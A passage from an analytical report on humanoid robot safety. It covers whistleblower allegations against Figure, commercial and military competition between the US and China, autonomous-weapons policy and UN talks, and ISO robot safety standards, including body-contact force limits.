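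Many ordinary factory arms could also break a skull, which is why factories keep people out of their reach. Gruendel's more serious allegation is that Figure's employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or a reliable emergency stop. One malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless steel door. On another occasion a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning, but Gruendel says that Figure had no system for recording them.

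Gruendel says he warned Adcock in a message that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no reply. He also told Edelberg to move staff away from the robots immediately. Figure began work on a certified emergency stop but later dropped the certification. The reason may have been technical, since a stop is hard to certify on a robot that falls when it loses power. Another safety feature was removed because, Gruendel alleges, an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

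### The dismissal and Figure's answer

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. He says the company told him the reason was a change in business direction. When he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that he had been dismissed for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods Figure would discredit in court.

The change in the stated reason for his dismissal helps Gruendel's case, as does the $10,000 annual raise he says he received the day after the force test, with a note praising his work. But employers often give a polite reason when they dismiss someone, and an employee can be doing well in July and fall out with his managers in August for reasons unrelated to safety. Figure may also cite a June 2025 LinkedIn post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach" and its battery. The post would be weak evidence,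 because a safe battery doesn't reduce the force of a robot's punch and staff seldom criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, explains the legal grounds for Gruendel's case against Figure. California forbids employers to punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, or for complaining about working conditions. If a dismissal comes within 90 days of such a complaint, the law presumes retaliation, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel also claims that his dismissal violated public policy. He could win without proving that Figure's robots were unsafe, because a reasonable belief may be enough. Even if the robots were unsafe, Figure could still defeat his claims by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway.

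No ruling, counterclaim or settlement appears to have been reported by December 2026, so all of this remains allegation. The force tests may now be hard to repeat because Figure had most of its retired Figure 02 robots melted down in a Finnish steelworks in September 2026, reportedly to protect its designs. The original test data, or new tests on any robots Figure kept, could still settle the matter.

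### American investors and their deadlines

Figure's investors valued it at $39 billion in September 2025. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) describes this as a 15-fold increase since early 2024. That valuation depends on robots the company hasn't yet built. According to Thubron, Figure forecast that it would have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, bringing in $9 billion in revenue. By April 2026 it had delivered just over 350 of its newer Figure 03 model and said it was making one every hour. At that pace, running day and night, it would make about 32,000 more by the end of 2029, so it would have to build robots about six times as fast to meet the forecast.

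In September 2026 the company announced that it would spend at least $3.5 billion on Nvidia chips by the following year, although it had raised only about $1.9 billion since its founding. It will soon need new investors or many paying customers, and a long pause for safety testing could delay both.

Tesla has other income, but Elon Musk has tied its future to its Optimus robot. Fortune (2025) quotes his prediction that Optimus will be "overwhelmingly the value of the company". In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk, and one of its milestones is the delivery of a million robots, regardless of their injury record. Musk had spoken of building thousands of Optimus robots in 2025, but Tesla fell far short, largely because of trouble with the hands. The robot wasn't yet useful enough to sell, so the delay isn't evidence of caution.

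Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after merging with a company set up to take another business public. Its managers now have to explain every disappointing quarter to shareholders. But they also have to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue them for hiding one.

If Gruendel's account is accurate, the two prospective investors wanted a serious safety plan and viewed Figure more favorably because it had one. Their mistake was to invest without making sure that the company followed the plan. Investors could avoid this by holding back part of their money until an outside laboratory has tested the robot, much as banks release a building loan in stages.

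### Price cuts and a bubble warning in China

Chinese makers are under pressure mainly from one another. On 27 November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them startups or companies from other industries. The agency feared that near-identical robots would flood the market and leave less room for research.

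Prices fell quickly that year. In July Unitree launched a small humanoid, the R1, at 39,900 yuan (about $5,600), and in October the startup Noetix offered one called Bumi for 9,998 yuan (about $1,400). Cheap robots leave little money for hidden safety equipment. If a backup controller and its sensors cost 3,000 yuan, they would add 3% to the price of a 99,000-yuan robot and 30% to that of a Bumi. But a Bumi weighs only about 12 kg and can do much less damage when it falls. Price competition is more dangerous when the robots are large, because their makers face the same pressure to cut costs but can't rely on low weight to protect people.

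Stock listings add deadlines. UBTech has traded in Hong Kong since 2023, in 2025 AgiBot arranged to take control of a company listed in Shanghai, and Unitree has applied to list there. Venture capital contracts in China often oblige a company or its founder to buy back the investors' shares if the company hasn't listed by an agreed date. A founder with such a contract has a personal reason to show rising sales before the deadline. The airlines Madsen studied were least safe in a similar situation, when a target was still just within reach.

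The planning agency wanted fewer copycat companies and more research, which suggests that the government does not want speed at any cost. Seven months after the agency's warning, however, two other central bodies launched the drive to put humanoids into workplaces by the end of 2026. A company can satisfy both aims by being one of the few to survive and by deploying robots quickly, which gives the stronger firms another reason to hurry.

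### Companies that took more care

Some companies have accepted limits on what their robots do or where they work. Agility has kept people out of the area where Digit works in warehouses, and has said that a later version will be safe enough to work alongside them. Its customers are probably the main reason. A warehouse operator has a legal duty to protect its workers and often employs safety staff who can reject a robot. Keeping people out also does little to limit Digit's usefulness, because it mostly moves plastic crates between fixed points and doesn't need anyone beside it.

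Households can't fence off a kitchen, so makers of home robots have to limit the robot itself. 1X built Neo to weigh about 30 kg, with a soft covering, and has said it shouldn't handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. These limits make Neo less useful, but a company that hopes to sell robots to families has an obvious reason to accept them.

Export sales are another motive. AgiBot announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had obtained Chinese, European and American certificates. The certificates let AgiBot sell the A2 abroad, but not all of them concern injuries. The American one, from the Federal Communications Commission, covers radio emissions.

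Figure has taken similar steps. In January 2025 it announced a centre for humanoid safety, put Gruendel in charge of it and promised regular public updates on testing. About five weeks after dismissing him, it introduced its next robot, the Figure 03, which has soft materials and a protected battery. If Gruendel's account is true, Figure improved safety features that buyers can see and that help sell a robot, such as soft materials, while neglecting precautions that only its own staff would notice, such as keeping a log of near misses. A company is likely to do this when its main reason to be careful is pressure from customers rather than inspectors.

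Unitree has taken the cheaper course of warning buyers on its website that its humanoids are powerful and telling them to keep everyone at a safe distance. The advice is sound, but it leaves the buyer responsible for following it, and an amusement park that wants children close to the show may not do so.

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, is more cautious than any of these makers. In a September 2025 essay, he advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. According to Gizmodo, he also predicted in the essay that today's humanoids won't learn to use their hands skilfully, despite the billions investors are spending. Brooks competes with the humanoid makers. He co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and is now its chief technology officer. But his advice to keep a distance follows from the energy a humanoid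 releases when it falls.

### National rivalry or commerce

If rivalry between the United States and China makes companies careless, people inside them are likely to mention the other country when they skip a safety step. An American manager might say there is no time for a safety test because Unitree is ahead, or a Chinese manager might cite a national target. If the pressure is commercial, they are likely to mention investors, customers or domestic competitors. The following table applies this test to the cases above.

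| Decision | Reason, and where it comes from | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Figure rejected proposals to reduce risk (alleged) | speed to market, according to Gruendel | either |
| Figure blocked safety measures (alleged) | the robot would impress investors less, according to Gruendel | commercial |
| Figure removed a safety feature (alleged) | an engineer disliked its appearance, according to Gruendel | neither |
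| Agility kept people away from Digit | customers' duties to their workers (inferred) | commercial, but in favour of safety |
| 1X limited what Neo handles | the needs of household buyers (inferred) | commercial, but in favour of safety |
| AgiBot obtained foreign certificates | access to export markets (inferred) | commercial, but in favour of safety |

None of the press accounts of Gruendel's complaint quotes an executive mentioning China. Mike Kalil reports that Gruendel's complaint put the blame on company values such as "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless". Kalil names Tesla, 1X, Sunday Robotics and Tangible Robots as competitors, and he counts all of them as American. The timing also suggests financial pressure, since the alleged cuts to the safety plan came as a funding round closed, not after a Chinese breakthrough.

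In April 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla investors he was concerned that Chinese companies would take second through tenth place in humanoid robots, but he didn't use this to justify dropping a precaution. Two months later, Tesla sued a former Optimus engineer who had founded a startup in California, seeking to protect its robot secrets. Tesla's lawyers accused him of exploiting its work for commercial gain, according to Fortune.

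This test can miss geopolitical pressure, because an executive who fears Unitree may just say "we need to ship". Investors may also pay more for an American humanoid company because they expect Washington to favour it over Chinese ones, in which case engineers experience national rivalry as a demand from investors. Commercial and geopolitical pressure are even harder to separate in China, where state-backed funds invest in robot makers and state-owned companies buy from them, so a sales target can be both commercial and political.

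In July 2026 Washington restricted new foreign-made robots, which protects American makers from much of their Chinese competition at home and creates a better test of what was causing the hurry. American makers should now take more time over safety if they were hurrying because they feared losing American customers to Chinese companies, but little should change if the pressure came from investors and domestic competitors. Figure doesn't seem to have slowed down, since it announced its $3.5 billion chip purchase two months after the restrictions, but spending on chips isn't a measure of safety. The length of test programmes before and after July 2026 would be a usable measure if companies published it.

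No survey seems to have asked robot engineers in either country about time pressure. A useful one would ask them anonymously whether anyone had shortened or skipped a safety test in the past year, who decided to do it and what reason that person gave. It would be most useful in China, where no robot engineer is known to have brought a public case like Gruendel's. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that Chinese companies are more careful, because an engineer there may have more to lose by suing and less chance of finding another job in the industry. For now, the best evidence may come from Figure's messages and test records, which Gruendel's lawyers can demand before a trial, though a settlement would probably keep them private.

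## Military robots

Companies such as Figure and Unitree feel pressure mainly from investors and from competitors in their own countries. An army has no domestic competitors, so when it hurries, a foreign enemy is much more likely to be the reason. The argument that rivalry between countries lowers safety is therefore strongest for military robots, although armies also have good reasons to insist on reliable machines.

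### Delay, secrecy and the security dilemma

A government may fear losing a war if it fields a weapon a year late, whereas a company that launches a robot a year late loses sales, some of which it can win back. In the two-firm game described earlier, the government would have a very large R (the extra loss from a rival's victory), which favours haste.

Secrecy adds to the fear, because an army can seldom take apart an enemy's weapon before a war, as a robot maker can with a competitor's humanoid. Neither army publishes full test results, so each may suspect the other of skipping tests even when it hasn't. Civilians near the fighting are among the people most at risk from a faulty military robot, but they aren't its maker's customers and usually can't sue anyone, so liability, which can make a company careful, has little effect here.

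Scholars of international relations describe a related problem, the security dilemma. A state arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Ground robots are hard to tell apart in this way because the same legged machine could carry water to a trench, guard a base or lead an assault on a building, depending on its software and whether it has a gun. It is less clear whether robots make attacking easier, since they could spare an attacker's soldiers but could also hold a defensive position cheaply.

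Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has argued that military competition in AI is dangerous but should not be called an arms race. In *Killer Apps* (2019), he warned that the perception of a race could lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI systems, which he considered a greater danger to each country than falling behind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) notes that an arms race usually means two states increasing their forces or military spending unusually fast against each other, and that AI accounted for less than 1% of American defence spending. AI is also a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Scharre still thought that military competition could lead states to cut testing short and let fighting move too fast for people to control.

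His objection to the phrase applies even more strongly to humanoids. The best-known American contract for them is worth $24 million, or about 0.002% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. His warning applies however much either side spends, because a military can deploy even a cheap robot without enough testing.

The main counterargument is that armed forces need reliable machines more than most buyers do. A robot that shoots a soldier on its own side, or falls over in a doorway during an assault, helps the enemy. Armies also write their own requirements, test products on their own ranges and can reject them, whereas a buyer such as a theme park has to trust the seller.

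However, self-interest doesn't always lead armies to fix dangerous faults. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises and that nobody had properly fixed them. The United States had a strong incentive to fix them and was not competing with a military equal. Armies also have less incentive to build robots that recognise enemies trying to surrender than robots that recognise their own soldiers.

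### What the two armies have shown and fielded

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup, has a $24 million Pentagon contract to test, but not to field, its Phantom humanoids. Eric Trump, the president's son, is the company's chief strategy adviser. He told Fox Business in *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* that "we must win this race" and that he invested partly because of pressure to surpass China. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the $24 million covers research agreements with the army, navy and air force, and a person would have to confirm any use of weapons.

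There are still few of these robots. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* that the company had deployed about ten. He called its earlier target of 10,000 by the end of 2026 "pretty ambitious". Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal records and outside experts contradict some of the company's claims about its contracts and battlefield deployments.

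In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom robots to Ukraine to test them at carrying supplies and scouting, according to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*. The trials exposed weaknesses, and the company says the next version will resist water and dust and survive shocks of about 100 G, compared with 12 to 15 G for the first. A body that falls 0.8 m and stops within 1 cm decelerates at an average of about 80 G, so an ordinary fall onto hard ground could have broken the first version. A tougher Phantom could still injure a soldier if it fell on one, because it weighs 80 kg. Pathak said weapons tests might begin in 2027.

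A Reuters investigation from September 2026, which The Indian Express published as *From dance floor to war*, found that Chinese military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements. Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. One study, from a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology, modelled six robots helping soldiers clear a building room by room with equipment that might exist in five to ten years. It didn't specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire or what they should do if they met civilians. A 2025 article in the Chinese army's newspaper discussed how robots might get authority to fire at a living target once a person had verified it.

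Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a full-sized humanoid called Fuxi in August 2026. The company describes using it for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance, and also offers a system for controlling it remotely. This information comes from Norinco's own claims rather than from test results.

Four-legged robots have got further. Chinese soldiers took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and robot dogs later moved ahead of infantry in a practice assault. The US Army tested a robot dog with a rifle turret in Saudi Arabia in 2024, mainly for shooting down drones. Unitree and Boston Dynamics signed a pledge in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but manufacturers have little control over what buyers attach to them later.

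| Programme | What the army or company has shown | What has entered service | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's Phantom | trials in Ukraine and with the US Air Force, by its own account | no armed robots known | failure rates, and the results of the Pentagon's tests |
| US Army humanoid competition | a call for designs, with tests of up to ten finalists due in 2026 | nothing known | the results |
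| Chinese army purchases | tenders for a humanoid in 2025 and for a $300,000 training-data system in 2026 | Reuters found no armed humanoid in an operational unit | whether anyone filled the tenders |
| Norinco's Fuxi | company materials | nothing known | how it performs outside them |
| Chinese armed robot dogs | live exercises | exercises only, as far as is known | how many exist, and who or what decides to fire |
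| American armed robot dogs | weapons trials | unarmed patrols at air bases | whether any unit plans to adopt the armed version |

Both countries are interested in armed legged robots, and both cite ways they could help soldiers. But there is no public evidence that either army has put an armed humanoid into service before it was ready. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that military use had "a longer way to go", according to Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, though he expected the robots to be used in large numbers once the technology improved and costs fell.

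### The Pentagon's rules

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. The term depends on what a weapon does, not on its shape, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so a fixed gun that fires by itself may qualify, while a remotely controlled humanoid with a rifle doesn't. The term has no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

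The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main requirements are as follows:

1. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. Testers must check the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon.
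3. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
4. Lawyers must review it under the laws of war.
5. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The directive does not ban weapons without a human "in the loop", although some people describe it that way. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, without approving each shot. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

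The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. An unarmed humanoid that carries ammunition could still crush a soldier's hand, but it would not need a weapons review, so its physical safety depends on ordinary military safety rules. A remotely controlled armed humanoid would need a legal review and testing but not the two senior approvals.

Human approval can also become a formality. If one operator supervises 20 robots and each requests permission to fire once every five minutes, the operator receives four requests a minute and has 15 seconds for each. The operator could comply with a rule that a person must confirm every attack, but would have little time to notice that a target was a civilian.

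A small survey suggests that some Pentagon AI projects don't fully follow the department's softer guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of them weapons, and compared their answers with six principles of responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early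 stage, so it can't show how common these problems are.

### Did Washington relax a requirement because of a rival?

The most direct statement that competition could lead to more autonomous weapons is in the US military's doctrine for choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 without an announcement. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text suggests that the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require fully autonomous systems. This is an example of the security dilemma, because a rival's progress becomes a reason to give machines more freedom. However, the passage is in a chapter about the future and doesn't authorise anything. The revision also warns of serious moral and legal problems and adds material on protecting civilians. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always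 in the loop for critical decisions.

Directive 3000.09 is also due to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum cites the rapid progress of AI as the reason and also calls for systems that respect the chain of command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing rules have become looser, stricter or just clearer.

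Other decisions have reduced checks more directly. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. Two months later he rescinded restrictions on buying and approving small drones, citing as a reason the millions of cheap drones that adversaries were making. Those restrictions mostly concerned procurement, not the decision to fire.

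In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and that a military service may not repeat a safety review unless something material has changed. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. This is sensible when a drone may attack tomorrow, and avoiding duplicate reviews need not reduce safety. The memo covers only defences against drones. Applying the same principle to armed ground robots would be riskier because they would operate among people.

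The largest push is Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026 to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command must begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved one-sentence mission mentions speed, scale and cost but not safety, though a mission that short leaves out a lot. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the army also wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028.

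According to the same article, one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. This resembles the space race, when the organisations that had to meet a deadline also judged whether the spacecraft was ready. Halving the independent testing office makes the arrangement more worrying.

A Senate committee's defence bill goes partly in the other direction. It would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

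The United States has sped up approvals, reduced the number of independent testers and officially argued that rivals may force full autonomy. It has not yet made a public decision to drop its requirements for human judgment or realistic testing because of China.

### China's position and practice

China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. Beijing has defined the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly, though its statement sounds stricter than the American phrase about appropriate judgment. In papers for the United Nations talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any stage, nobody can switch it off, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A robot that picked its own targets but had an off switch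 could fall outside the definition.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires China, as a party, to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it conducts similar reviews under its own rules. China has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and it is not known who reviews Chinese military robots, what tests they must pass or whether any has failed.

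This makes it impossible to say whether China has relaxed a requirement in response to the United States. China's army has its own reasons for caution, because the ruling party insists on controlling the armed forces and has reason to distrust a machine that might act without orders. The published studies also dwell on technical problems. But American planners who see only robot dogs with rifles on Chinese state television have little evidence of that caution and may assume the worst.

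### The talks on autonomous weapons

Most of the negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of government experts on autonomous weapons had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the review conference in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

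The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than just discuss one, but it may be voluntary, and robots could change a great deal by 2028.

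The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement while others that dislike it stay quiet. Because the United States opposed binding rules, it is hard to know whether China would have accepted them.

Votes in the UN General Assembly are more revealing because a majority can pass a resolution there. The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against a similar text in 2025. China abstained both times. In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, but press accounts of the total don't include the US and Chinese votes.

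A separate series of summits covers responsible military AI more broadly. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. Of the two, only the United States supported the document from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries move fast.

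China's position has been fairly steady and vague, while the US has moved from support to opposition. The change came with a new administration that distrusts international AI rules in general, so competition with China is only one possible explanation. Still, an agreement can't reassure either country about the other if neither signs it.

### Why software limits are hard to check

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A robot that waits for a human's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference can be a few lines of code. An army could install different software after an inspection and restore the approved version before the next one. Letting foreign inspectors read the code would also show them how to jam or deceive the robot.

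People watching a robot from a distance cannot tell whether an operator approved a shot, and even after an attack, the public evidence often doesn't show how much a human was involved.

Tamper-evident records would help a little. Each robot could log every request to fire and every human answer, and the army could regularly deposit a hash of the log, a short code computed from its contents, with a neutral body. After a disputed attack, the army would release the log, and anyone could compare its hash with the deposited one to see whether the log had been altered since. But a matching hash can't show that the log was accurate when the hash was deposited, or that the army had no other robots running without logs.

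In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest limits on physical features that outsiders can observe. For ground robots, states could agree not to mount weapons on legged machines, or to keep armed ones away from a particular border. Satellites and photographs would catch some violations, though soldiers can attach a rifle mount in minutes. Such limits would also cover remotely controlled robots, which armies may be less willing to give up. Under new rules, China already treats some legged robots as militarily useful and requires licences to export them.

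## International technical standards for robots

An international technical standard would give Chinese and American robot makers the same tests to pass. Laboratories can buy most civilian robots and test them, for example by measuring what happens when they are pushed over, whereas opposing armies can't inspect each other's robots. If buyers everywhere insisted on the tests, neither country's companies could win orders by skipping them, which would remove one cause of a race to the bottom on safety.

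### How ISO makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China represents China. A new standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A member proposes a subject, and the countries on the relevant technical committee vote on whether to start.
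2. Experts nominated by those countries write a first draft in a working group.
3. The committee's members comment on a committee draft until they reach consensus.
4. Members vote on a draft international standard, which needs the approval of at least 75% of those voting.
5. They vote again on a final draft, with the same threshold, and ISO publishes it.

Experts argue over the wording of a draft standard, but only countries vote on it, with one vote each. Under the thresholds in ISO's July bulletin (ISO 2026), if 17 countries voted, 13 would have to approve the draft, so five could block it. Neither the United States nor China could block it alone, though either can block agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. However, a country that loses the vote doesn't have to adopt the standard. ISO can't compel anyone to follow its standards, and it doesn't certify products.

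### How a voluntary standard gains force

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference on humanoid robots in Seoul that standards aren't law but market pressure leads companies to follow them. She said a company has little choice if a customer or regulator demands a certificate (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*).

A carmaker can write a standard into its purchase contracts, so that a supplier whose robots don't meet it is in breach. Governments can do the same when they buy robots. An insurer can charge more for a robot that hasn't passed the standard's tests, or refuse to cover it. After an accident, the victim's lawyer can cite the standard as evidence that the industry knew how to prevent the injury.

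A standard can have legal effect without being compulsory. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for a particular law, benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it has to prove that the method meets those requirements. Intertek (2026), which sells certification, calls the harmonised standard the most defensible route, and most manufacturers would probably agree.

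### Industrial robots and the contact limits

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace with tools, fences and people. The 2011 edition didn't deal properly with robots that work beside people, so in 2016 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of Part 2 includes much of this specification. The new Part 1 also requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, and defines 81 terms, up from 38.

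The specification sets limits for each area of the body. The limit is lower when a robot presses or traps a person than when it strikes a brief blow from which the person can recoil.

| Area of the body | Limit when the robot presses | Limit for a brief blow |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none allowed |
| Forehead | 130 N | none allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N |
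| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N |

Separate limits on pressure keep a robot from pressing a sharp edge into someone with an otherwise permitted force. Researchers derived these limits by measuring the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so the limits may not suit children, who make up much of the audience at robot shows.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

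v = F / √(μ × k)

Here F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ comes from 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg is therefore allowed to hit someone's chest at up to 0.84 metres per second.

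The same formula shows why contact limits can't make a falling humanoid safe. If a 70 kg robot topples like a stiff rod, the effective mass at its top is about a third of the total, or 23 kg, so the limit is 0.46 metres per second. If the robot is 1.8 m tall and its head hits a standing person's chest 1.3 m above the floor, the head is moving at √(3 × 9.81 × 0.5), or about 3.8 metres per second, which is eight times the limit. Padding would help, but probably not by a factor of eight, so designers have to prevent falls or keep people out of the way.

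ISO 10218 does not address this problem. Part 1 excludes mobile platforms, service robots that interact with the public, and consumer products for the home.

### Robots in shops and homes

ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use, which would include most of the humanoids now in shops and parks. The current edition, from 2014, deals with personal care robots. ISO began revising it in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Countries voted on the draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, from the Serbian standards institute ISS.

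In June 2026 ISO still listed the text as awaiting approval. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that in September a French trade magazine checked five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. There is no sign that this had changed by December.

The revised standard bases its safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and covers the reliability of safety controls in more detail. But Aaron Prather of ASTM International, an American standards organisation, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of robots that have to balance. His slides summarise 18 months of work by a humanoid study group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The group also thought that existing standards neglect untrained users and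 the emotional influence of a machine that looks human. For example, a visitor may assume that a robot with a face can see them, and step closer than they would to a forklift.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

ISO 25785-1 is the first ISO standard intended for dynamically stable robots. Its proposal identified a gap between three existing standards. According to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in factories.

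Franklin said the industry struggled to agree on what a humanoid is, because the number of arms, legs and wheels varies so much. The working group therefore defined the robots by their need for active balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It does not cover a humanoid on a broad base that stays upright without power.

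The draft also applies only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, such as by remote control. So although many people describe it as the standard for humanoids, it would not have covered any of the injuries at public events in China.

| Document | What it covers | Latest known status | Time taken or planned |
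|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | industrial robots and their installation | published | nearly eight years |
| ISO 13482, second edition | service robots in homes and businesses | final draft awaiting approval | five years so far |
| ISO 25785-1 | self-balancing robots in industrial workplaces | committee draft | three years, to about May 2028 |
| ISO 25785-2 | installation of those robots | planned | no date known |

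Members approved the ISO 25785-1 project in May 2025, with a 36-month schedule that Franklin called fast for a standard. ISO 10218 took about eight years, according to The Robot Report. If ISO 25785-1 took as long, it would appear in 2033.

### Proposals for stopping and falling

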